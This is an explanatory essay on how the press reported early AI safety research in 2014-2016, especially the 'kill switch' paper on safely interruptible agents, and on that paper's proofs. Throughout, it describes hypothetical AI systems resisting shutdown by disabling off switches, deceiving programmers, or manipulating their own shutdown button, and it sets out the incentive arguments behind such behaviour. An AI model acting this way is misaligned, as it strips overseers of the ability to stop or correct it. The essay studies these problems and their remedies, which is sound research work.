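# Press coverage of early AI safety research and what it distorted

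## Background: the off-switch problem and the news about AI in 2014-2016

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. It was a small field in the mid-2010s, but in June 2016 one of its conference papers became worldwide news. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, examined a bias in learning algorithms. A program that people keep interrupting may learn to avoid the interruptions. On 1 June, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, posted a notice, *New paper* (2016), that described the subject as "error-tolerant agent designs". Within the week, HotHardware published *Google's DeepMind Is Developing An AI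 Kill Switch*, whose headline continued "To Prevent A Skynet Apocalypse", a reference to the computer network that makes war on people in the *Terminator* films. On 8 June, TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind's kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016) presented the research as reassurance for Irish readers afraid of "robotic overlords".

### Reward, policy and the reason to avoid shutdown

A reinforcement learning agent, the kind of program Orseau and Armstrong wrote about, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. For example, the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner might write a reward function, a rule that scores the machine's actions, with one point for each gram of dust it collects and minus five for hitting a chair. At first the machine moves more or less at random. It keeps a running estimate of how many points tend to follow each move in each spot,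 and gradually chooses the moves with higher estimates more often. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation (by the sofa, turn left; on the carpet, slow down).

The designer controls only the reward function, and nobody writes the policy by hand. A mistake in the reward function can cause very odd behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong cite a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely because it could not lose while the game was paused.

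The agent counts future points too. It tries to maximise a sum of the form r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about a third of a point now. Anything that cuts the session short therefore reduces the agent's total. If the owner keeps lifting the vacuum cleaner away from the top of the stairs and switching it off, the machine loses the points it would have collected afterwards. Its estimates for the landing fall, and it may stop cleaning there, even though it has no concept of an owner or a switch. This is roughly the bias that the 2016 paper was meant to remove.

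The older worry, which most of the news stories drew on, concerns a machine that does know what its switch is for. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings the following February, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a robot built only to play good chess, which has a reason to stay plugged in because it can't play chess once someone unplugs it.

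The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the point more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent that places no value on its own survival may still have a reason to survive, because in many situations it can advance its goal only if it still exists. Bostrom disliked calling this a "drive" because the word suggests a human-like urge. People don't have a drive to fill in tax returns, for example, even though doing so helps them get most other things they might want.

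A robot can have a reason to disable its off switch without fear, malice or a wish to live. Suppose it values finishing an errand at V, someone will switch it off first with probability p, and the time and effort of disabling the switch would subtract c from that value. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V and disabling it is worth V − c, so disabling is better whenever pV is greater than c. If the errand is worth 10 points and the chance of shutdown is one in ten, the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever c is less than 1 point.

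Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the same reasoning to a general audience in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, in the issue of June 2016. He dismissed Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machines as "just silly". In the very next paragraph he explained that a robot with the sole instruction to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might get in its way. Both statements are consistent, but a hurried reader could easily come away with only the second. (Russell's remedy was a robot that is unsure what people want and therefore gains from leaving them the switch. His group at Berkeley soon turned this into a mathematical model, the off-switch game.)

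Omohundro allowed for exceptions to the argument, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. Bostrom limited it to agents with goals that extend into the future and enough intelligence to see what serves those goals. He also noted that software able to copy itself might have little reason to protect any one copy. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled stronger objections from listeners. Some stood up red in the face to object, and others told him that he was treating machines as people or that the logic held only for creatures that had evolved. Neither of these last two complaints applies to the calculation above, which assumes no feelings and no evolution.

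*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from a Dutch research group in Responsible Intelligent Systems, made the more telling objection that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is right for the chess programs that existed. A program that represents only board positions has no p and c to compare, so it does nothing to stop someone from pulling the plug. The off-switch problem begins with a system that can model the world beyond the board, including its own switch. In 2014 that was a claim about future machines, but headlines tended to omit the word "future".

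### Corrigibility and indifference

Researchers had begun to look for a remedy several years before the press took an interest. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a scenario more sensational than most of the later news stories, in which a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A clever enough AI would neutralize the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaved. Armstrong therefore proposed keeping the detonator but changing how the AI valued the outcomes.

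In his model the AI has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of the world, and it acts to maximize the expected number. Armstrong picks a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the charge goes off. In every world where it does, he adjusts the utility by subtracting the average the AI expected with an explosion and adding the average it expected without one. If the AI expected 10 from carrying on and 0 from destruction, every world with an explosion gains 10 points, and the two outcomes have equal expected utility. The AI then gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion, so it has no reason to capture the detonator. The method is attractive because the designers need access only to the AI's utility function and don't have to understand its goals. It does not make the AI good, so an AI inclined to defect would still defect, probably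 without first trying to disable the explosives. Armstrong also warned that an AI able to redesign itself might undo the effect.

The wider name for what these researchers wanted is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper that counted Armstrong among its authors, called an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break (or at least reports the damage), and preserves the programmers' power to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. They then cut the subject down to one small puzzle, the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The task is to write a utility function under which the agent

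1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent the press;
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about;
4. builds only new agents that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise gets on with its normal job.

Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious approach, giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down, can fail in two ways. If the reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss to stop people reaching the button, for example by deceiving them. The agent will also accept some loss to get the button pressed if the reward is too high, which could mean doing harm on purpose so that alarmed programmers reach for it. Armstrong's correction is a way to find the balance between the two, and the paper's longest passage is a test of it.

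The correction fails there in two ways. First, an agent with the correction will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy building machinery, and making the machines obey a stop command would take a little extra effort. The correction compensates the agent for any loss it would suffer after a press, so it skips the effort. Second, the agent may arrange for its own shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, so that the button is left alone only when the coin lands heads. Because the correction makes a press worth exactly as much as the agent expects without one, the plan scores 10, and the agent builds the arm.

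The authors concluded that a solution did not yet exist. They also wrote, twice, that they did not expect to use these methods to install shutdown buttons on real machines; the button was a toy model for studying incentives. All of this work, including Armstrong's detonator, assumes that a means of stopping the machine already exists. The unsolved problem is how to build a machine with no reason to interfere with it, so newspaper readers who pictured scientists inventing a button misunderstood the research. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower version of the problem and proved that interruptions do not bias some learning algorithms.

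### What reporters already had to hand

The takeover story, which presents research as a defence against machines that seize control from people, was in print two years before the kill switch coverage. In April 2014 Omohundro published a journal article on the same theme as his 2008 paper. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced it on the newswire Cision with a press release titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which compared the danger to the plot of a *Terminator* film. The science news site Phys.org ran the text on 17 April and kept the *Terminator* comparison, but replaced the publisher's alarming title with a drier one, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014).

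Patrick Tucker's *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* (2014), a story for the military affairs site Defense One, opened with *Transcendence*, a film due in cinemas that Friday about a power-hungry computer program. Most of the rest is a fair account of Omohundro's argument, with an explanation of utility functions and a long quotation about the chess robot. Tucker then interpreted the argument to mean that a more logical robot is more likely "to fight you to the death". Omohundro's claim was conditional: such systems are likely to do harm unless people design them very carefully. The headline turned it into a forecast. Not all of the alarming language came from Tucker, though. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on his own website, Omohundro had written that the seemingly harmless chess robot "will become a killer".

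Famous people then gave the theme a much larger audience. Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told CNBC television in June 2014 that AI could have a dangerous outcome and mentioned *Terminator* as an example, according to a digest of *Guardian* reports at Manchester University. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported. On 24 October, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked him about AI. Musk replied that "if I were to guess", AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and added that with AI "we are summoning the demon", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Six days earlier, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) had made public the corrigibility paper, whose abstract describes the shutdown problem as "wide-open".

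Elon Musk's demon metaphor made the headlines. *The Independent* ran Finamore and Dutta's (2014) *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* on 26 October. A day later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. eTeknix's *Elon Musk* carried a picture labelled "terminator 2". Musk had referred to film himself, saying that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" next to what might come. His qualifier, "if I were to guess", got less attention, although it was the part a careful reader most needed.

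The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in early December, telling the BBC in an interview that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Sutherland (2014) reported this for a weather service under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns 'artificial intelligence could spell the end'*, which omits "full" from the quotation. That word had limited the warning to machines far beyond any that existed. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* opened with a "robot revolution", a phrase that does not appear in the sentence it then quoted, though the London business paper did report that Hawking had been answering a question about the software he used to speak.

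In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many AI researchers, including DeepMind's founders. The letter was mild in tone, emphasising the benefits of AI and calling for more work on making systems reliable and useful. The accompanying research agenda covered topics from liability for self-driving cars to the control of very capable machines. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research that month. Some time after July 2015, Scientific American's column *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* combined these events into one story, in which Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had all been responding to Tegmark's initiative. That is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2014, in which Musk was answering an audience member and Hawking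 was answering a question about his speech software. The column did end with Tegmark's sober advice to plan ahead and steer carefully.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a DeepMind program trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. Few newspaper readers could have named DeepMind a year earlier, but now it stood for machines that outplay people. When the paper on interruptions appeared less than three months later, HotHardware's story could remind readers of both Musk's fears and Lee's defeat.

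Over the eighteen months from June 2016, the research and the stories about it appeared in this order:

- **June 2016:** the paper by Orseau and Armstrong, and the "kill switch" stories.
- **November 2016:** the off-switch game, from Russell's group at Berkeley. Stories about insecure robots followed in 2017.
- **June 2017:** a joint paper by DeepMind and the AI company OpenAI on training agents with human feedback.
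- **June 2017:** Facebook's paper on programs that bargain with each other. In late July and August came stories that the company had shut them down in alarm.
- **November 2017:** DeepMind's set of small test worlds for safety problems, with safe interruptibility among them.

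## Four judgements on the coverage

People who knew the research disagreed about what had gone wrong in these stories. Some blamed reporters for turning ordinary engineering into science fiction, and others said the alarm had come from researchers and their employers. Stuart Russell thought the danger was real but the films had the motive wrong. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, objected to the whole topic because she thought talk of a machine takeover distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Later critics added that the distraction suited the companies.

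### Ordinary engineering, reported as science fiction

In June 2016 New Scientist called the subject of Orseau and Armstrong's paper a "prosaic engineering problem". That description is easy to defend, because the bias the paper set out to remove, like the vacuum cleaner's tendency to avoid cleaning the landing, involves no rebellion. Coverage that presents the cure as a defence against Skynet misdescribes the problem and moves it from existing machines to imaginary ones. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, noted that people had hailed the paper as a way to "save the world", though it claimed no such thing. They were referring to a Newsweek story.

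The fullest explanation of why this kept happening is *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, an essay Zachary Lipton posted in spring 2017 on Approximately Correct, a blog he had founded. Lipton, then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, thought that demand for stories about AI had outrun the supply of people able to write them. Few academics had the interest or the talent to explain the field to the public, few journalists had the technical background, and opportunists filled the gap. He had seen the incentive himself when he blogged for the data science site KDnuggets, where articles about deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI, drew roughly ten times as many readers as those on other subjects. He also criticized established journalists, calling a Vanity Fair article on Musk and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, a "masterclass in low-quality,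 opportunistic journalism".

Lipton promised a separate essay on the failure of the press. The faults it would cover included confusing real technology with fiction, overstating how much neural networks resemble brains, and offering expert opinions without expertise. The first fault matters most for the kill switch stories.

A reader commented under the essay that Lipton was exaggerating the problem, since mainstream reports consistently distinguished existing narrow AI from hypothetical general AI. Lipton replied that misinformation far outweighed good coverage, though he named a few exceptions, including Katyanna Quach of The Register. He compared the situation to the press's failure to explain the derivatives market before the financial crash. Part of the problem was that anyone with a decent grasp of machine learning could earn an enormous salary, so newspapers struggled to train and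 keep reporters who understood it. He argued that cartoonish articles about string theory do little harm, but machine learning affects jobs and free speech, and voters who don't understand it can't make sensible decisions about regulating it.

Some journalists made the same charge against their own papers. In August 2017, The Hindu, an Indian daily, ran an agency story about Facebook's chatbots. The paper's readers' editor recalled the "shiver down my spine" on reading it, and cited it as an example of a dystopian story without a basis in fact.

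### Alarm from the laboratories

Arnold and Scheutz blamed the paper as well as reporters, writing that its image of a "big red button" had "naturally invited" people to think of a last-gasp emergency measure. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, opened its story with robots that "go rogue" and quoted Orseau telling the BBC that it was important to start working on AI safety "before any problem arises". His advice was sensible, but it leaves a reader expecting a problem.

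Lipton made a more general case against the laboratories in February 2019, in an essay that Zeus News carries. OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and said it would keep the model private because people might use it for impersonation or fake news. "The world promptly lost its mind," Lipton wrote. He considered the work good but ordinary, a step that any of dozens of research groups might have taken within a month or two, so he asked why it was news.

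Lipton argued that readers look for AI stories whether or not anything has happened. Journalists under pressure to produce more articles need a quick source, and the publicity blog of a famous laboratory is "just-reliable-enough", so whoever runs the blog can shape the story. He named DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook as frequent culprits, and accused OpenAI of often playing up the safety side of immature work. His example was New York Times coverage of a finding he thought unsurprising, that a reinforcement learning agent with the wrong reward function learns a policy its designers won't like.

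Lipton did not accuse the researchers of lying. He thought they might have been "genuinely concerned" when they saw the fake articles their program could write. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had openly said others could reproduce the work, and that it wanted only to buy a little time for people to discuss it. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

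The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus extended the charge to researchers who keep quiet. In The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), he called researchers "often complicit" because publicity can improve their funding and even their salaries. He complained that they often respond with silence or quiet approval when the press misrepresents their work. Corrections also reach fewer people. The Economist had published an interview with GPT-2 and called the answers "unedited", although the interviewer had picked each one from five candidates. Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Marcus described as a leading AI expert, praised the interview on Twitter and later issued a correction. By Marcus's count, people shared the praise about 75 times as often as the correction.

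Marcus was writing about exaggerated abilities, though, and it is less obvious why a company would exaggerate a danger. A company gains if people think its robot hand has worked out how to solve a Rubik's cube (another of his examples), but hardly gains if they think its products might resist being switched off. The law professor Ryan Calo offered an answer in Undark in 2023: "Doomsaying is great marketing." A technology that could end human existence must be very powerful, and a business without it will fear being left behind.

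### A real danger behind a crude picture

Russell's article in Scientific American took its account of the danger from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". In this account, the danger is a machine that does what its designers specified when they specified the wrong thing, rather than one that malfunctions or turns against anyone.

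Russell then argued against the easy answers. To researchers who would seal the machine behind a firewall and only ask it questions, he replied that nobody had yet invented a firewall secure against ordinary humans. Others, he said, would switch it off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". To those who thought such machines would never exist, he told how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day. It is a good anecdote, but it shows only that confident experts can be wrong.

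As a remedy, Russell proposed a robot whose sole purpose would be to realise human values. It would be uncertain what those values are and would learn about them by watching what people choose. It would keep its off switch working, since a person who reaches for the switch is probably about to prevent a mistake. Russell thought a solution was feasible but not easy, and that there were probably decades to find it. He also expected the market to help. If one badly designed household robot cooked the cat for dinner, nobody would buy another, so manufacturers have a strong reason to care about human values.

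That November, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, criticised the press and defended the worry in a single paragraph of *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risk comes from deploying a system that is better at pursuing objectives than the people who specified them, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. "Contrary to misrepresentations in the media", it need not come from a malevolent consciousness.

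Dafoe and Russell were answering the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had never asked about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers that question, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell was worried even though he had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

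Neither author defended the newspapers. Calling the stories crude but useful relies on the doubtful assumption that a reader who learns "a machine might resist its off switch" is better informed than one who reads nothing, even if the story gives the wrong reason. Someone who thinks the danger comes from malice may relax on hearing that programs have no feelings, or may suppose that a sturdier button would solve the problem, though Russell's argument supports neither conclusion.

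### Attention drawn from present harms

Crawford published her objection, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, in the New York Times in June 2016, the month of the kill switch stories. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. "This hand-wringing is a distraction," she argued, from the sexism, racism and other discrimination in systems that people already used. In her closing passage, which Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices raising these worries belonged to affluent white men, and that perhaps the biggest threat to them was an "artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced marginalization or bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

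Crawford and Calo (2016) made the argument at greater length in Nature that October. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They had helped to organise four workshops for a White House report on AI, and came away convinced that there was no agreed method for assessing how these systems affect people over time. For example, the news organisation ProPublica had found that software that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Another program, which predicted complications from pneumonia, recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared among the cases used to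 train the program to identify who needed further care.

Oddly, they also repeated the newspapers' mistake. In a passage on how companies try to avoid scrutiny, they wrote that Google had proposed a "red button" for its AI systems, which researchers could press if a system seemed to be getting out of control. Their source was Orseau and Armstrong's paper, which announces no such plan.

In May 2023 technology executives and many AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an Undark article responding to it, Calo argued that the subject appealed to companies for its marketing value and also because a hypothetical threat costs them little. He expected vague white papers, workshops and some donations to university laboratories, a pittance compared with the cost of dealing with bias, lost jobs and environmental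 damage. He allowed that society could in theory address both kinds of problem, but wrote that "money and attention are finite". He believed that most of the signatories were sincere, so his argument does not depend on bad faith.

This argument depends on how likely the danger is. Calo called the risk low, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* called extinction from a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", adding that work on present problems would help reduce the larger risk anyway. If the danger is greater than they thought, the shortage of money and attention is a reason to spend more of both on it.

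### Where the critics agree and where they part

Many of these critics held more than one of the four views. Lipton blamed both reporters and laboratories. When a reader asked what harm the misinformation did, Lipton came close to Crawford's position, answering that people worried about sentient AI and overlooked discrimination by algorithms, unemployment, and recommender systems built only to collect clicks. Russell thought that the press was wrong and the danger was real. Etzioni disagreed about the danger, but replied that he and Russell concurred "that the media has misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work".

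Crawford's complaint doesn't depend on accuracy, since a faultless article about the off-switch problem would take up as much space as a silly one. Her main disagreement is with Russell, over what deserves attention, and it matters only if more attention for one problem means less for the other.

The critics part on five questions:

1. **Did the stories misreport the papers?** Answering this means comparing each story with the proof or experiment it described. An alarming story may still be accurate, and a calm one may be wrong.
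2. **Where did the wording come from?** If a reporter took a phrase from the paper, a press notice or an interview, the researchers share responsibility for it.
3. **Was the danger real?** Russell's argument concerns machines that did not exist in 2016, so the behaviour of later systems is the better test. Even if they bear him out, a story that misdescribed its paper in 2016 still misdescribed it.
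4. **Did the stories displace attention from present harms?** Crawford and Calo assumed that they did. It is also possible that interest in AI grew so quickly that both subjects gained.
5. **Did money and research follow the headlines?** Marcus thought that publicity pays, and InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017), a news item about Lipton's essay, quoted an investor who said that machine learning could multiply a company's valuation by two to five. But that is money for AI businesses, and safety research may have had different backers with different reasons. Musk's $10 million, for one, came more than a year before the kill switch stories.

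## What the 2016 paper on interruptible agents proved

*Safely Interruptible Agents* consists of definitions and proofs about learning algorithms, with a few toy examples. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written the right reward function, so the only problem comes from people interrupting the machine while it is still learning. They ask which algorithms will keep learning the original task no matter how often people interrupt.

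### The warehouse robot

The paper's main example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down quickly and bring it indoors. The robot earns nothing for that trip.

Suppose for simplicity that the robot makes a single choice each time. Without the shutdowns, going outside is worth 1 and staying in is worth 0.6. If half its trips outside end in a shutdown, going outside is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. It would do so whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 40%. Its estimate of its reward is correct, but the shutdowns have unintentionally changed its task, and the owner still wants the boxes carried in.

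*Safely Interruptible Agents* notes in a footnote that one obvious fix, deleting every interrupted trip from the robot's training record, probably introduces a bias of its own. It cites a worked example, *removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, in which the true values of two actions are a third of a point and half a point (leaving the discount aside). Some of the episodes that follow the worse action pass through a state where someone always interrupts the agent. Deleting those episodes leaves only the worse action's good outcomes in the record, which raises its estimated value to two thirds. The agent then chooses that action and is interrupted more often than before.

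Orseau and Armstrong had fairly mundane uses in mind. In announcing the paper, they gave the example of a Mars rover training on Earth. When it rolls out of bounds, engineers switch it off and put it back at the start. Nobody will be on Mars to do that, so the rover should not learn to rely on it.

### An interruption as a change of policy

To the warehouse robot, a shutdown is part of the environment, like a wall or a flat battery. Orseau and Armstrong proposed to model it as a change inside the agent instead. When someone presses the button, another policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff", temporarily replaces the agent's own. The learning algorithm then processes the resulting actions as if the agent had chosen them itself.

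Three things define such an interruption:

- **I**, the rule for when to interrupt. It equals 1 when, say, a signal arrives from the operator's remote control or a sensor detects the edge of a cliff, and 0 when there is no reason to interrupt. Values in between are possible.
- **θ** (theta), a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often the interruption takes effect. It can change from one time step to the next.
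- **πᴵᴺᵀ**, the interruption policy, which the agent follows instead of its own policy π.

The interruption operator combines them into the policy that the agent really follows. The probability that it takes action a is

INT(π)(a) = θ·I·πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θ·I)·π(a)

where every term may depend on what has happened so far. If nobody presses the button, I is 0 and the agent follows π as usual. If someone does press it and θ is 0.9, the agent obeys with probability 0.9 and carries on with its own policy with probability 0.1.

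θ is the chance that the button works once someone has pressed it. It is easy to misread as the chance that a person presses the button, so "Safely Interruptible Agents" includes a remark to prevent this.

The paper's definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies from the same starting point. Take the history hₜ that the agent has lived through up to time t, interruptions included, and suppose that nobody will ever interrupt it again. Let V*(hₜ) be the discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from then on, and V^π(hₜ) the reward that the agent's own policy π would collect. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every rule I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, there is a sequence of θₜ that rises towards 1 and for which

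V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. In words, however people interrupt the agent, it ends up as good at the original task as if they had never done so. A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which permits lapses as long as they become rare. The condition that θ rises towards 1 is there to exclude a cheap solution, since an agent that ignored the button altogether would learn its task perfectly well.

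The definition is easy to satisfy once training is over, because the designer can apply the operator to the finished policy. It is harder to satisfy when people interrupt the agent while it is still learning.

### Why maximising reward is not enough

A small example in the paper shows how an agent that acts optimally under interruptions can fail this definition. The example has two states, two actions (a and b) and a discount γ of 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2, where a earns 1 again. But people interrupt the agent in state 2, which forces it to take b and earn nothing.

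Without interruptions, always taking action *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 and always taking action *b* is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, so *a* is the better choice.

Now let θ be one half. The first a still gives a reward of 1. The next step gives 1 only half the time, which adds 0.25 on average after discounting. All later steps together add less than 0.5 because of further interruptions, so the total is below 1.75. Nobody interrupts the agent in state 1, so always taking b still gives 1.8.

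An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will stay in state 1 permanently, and no one will interrupt it again. If the interruptions stopped, it would keep collecting 1.8 when it could have had 2, and this gap would never shrink. Orseau and Armstrong concluded that the best policy under interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible. A safely interruptible agent must keep going to state 2 and accept a lower total reward.

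### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-line repair

The main theorems concern two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry a little way towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest entry for s′
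- **Sarsa:** r + γ × the entry for the action that the agent really takes next in s′

Suppose the agent in the two-state example takes a in state 1, arrives in state 2, and someone forces it to take b. Once learning has settled, the highest entry for state 2 is the one for a, which equals 2, so Q-learning's target for a in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The forced action affects only the entry for b in state 2, whose low value is correct. In state 1, b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent keeps choosing a.

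Sarsa looks up the entry for b instead, because b is what happened. That entry is at most 1, so the target is at most 1.5. After enough interruptions, the estimate for a falls below 1.8 and the agent settles in state 1. Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions because it learns the value of its own policy with the interruptions included.

The repair changes one term in Sarsa's update, replacing the action the agent actually takes next with one drawn from the agent's own policy π, as if nobody had interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong called the result Safe Sarsa and proved that it is safely interruptible. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general explanation of the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Once the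 state and action are fixed, the reward and next state don't depend on θ. Sarsa's records also include the next action, which does depend on θ.

Both proofs rely on strong assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that has driven over a cliff can't return to its earlier states, so the paper's own example of when to interrupt a machine does not quite fit these assumptions.

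Orseau and Armstrong attributed the difference to Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy". But the difference actually depends on the equation that the algorithm ends up solving. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that a repaired Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, even though it is still on-policy. They also extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any change in an agent's actions. This exposed a drawback, because an agent that takes no account of such changes also won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

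### An agent that no computer could run

The paper's last theorem addresses whether only simple programs in simple worlds can have this property. It concerns an agent so powerful that no computer could run it. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which weighs up every environment that a computer program could describe and plans accordingly. AIXI does not explore enough to meet the definition, so Orseau and Armstrong used a related agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. This agent works through a fixed list of possible worlds, picks the first one that fits everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that world, with occasional bursts of random exploration.

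"Safely Interruptible Agents" made the agent explore more often, because the original version would have forced θ to rise extremely slowly. The paper then proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible, in the weaker, averaged sense, in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate. The proof works because some bursts of exploration escape interruption. If there are infinitely many of these bursts and they get long enough, the agent will eventually reject a wrong model of its world.

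"Safely Interruptible Agents" presented this result as a counterexample to the worry, which it attributed to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. The result does show that an agent can be very good at planning without resisting. But the agent plans as though it will never be interrupted, because the definition treats interruptions as part of the agent rather than part of the world. Under the rule that a robot gains by disabling its switch whenever pV is greater than c, this agent always calculates with p equal to zero.

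Critics of the result focused on this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in the wiki entry *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but wrote that it did not solve the general problem, "contrary to some uninformed media coverage". In his view, it does not cover an AI intelligent enough to foresee a shutdown before anyone has switched it off. He added that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, similarly argued that the approach works only if the agent's model of the world includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals.

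Readers of the announcement had raised the same doubt in the comments. One asked whether the method really made an AI indifferent to interruption, or just helped it avoid "a particular kind of distraction during the training phase". Another imagined an AI that reads the paper on the internet and decides to kill everyone in case they have installed a switch it doesn't know about. (The answer came back that such an AI badly needs an off switch.)

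I think the narrower reading is the right one.

The theorems cover what an algorithm learns from interruptions that have already happened. MIRI described safe interruptibility as "one piece" of corrigibility. It concerns people overriding an agent's everyday actions. Armstrong's older indifference method dealt with a different piece, making an agent indifferent to people changing its goals.

### The trouble with theta

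Contrary to what most people would expect, the robot in this framework has to ignore the emergency button now and then, at least while it is learning. If θ were 1 and someone interrupted the robot every time it came near the loading bay, it would never act on its own policy there. It could not find out what most of its actions do in that spot, and its estimates for them would stay wrong forever.

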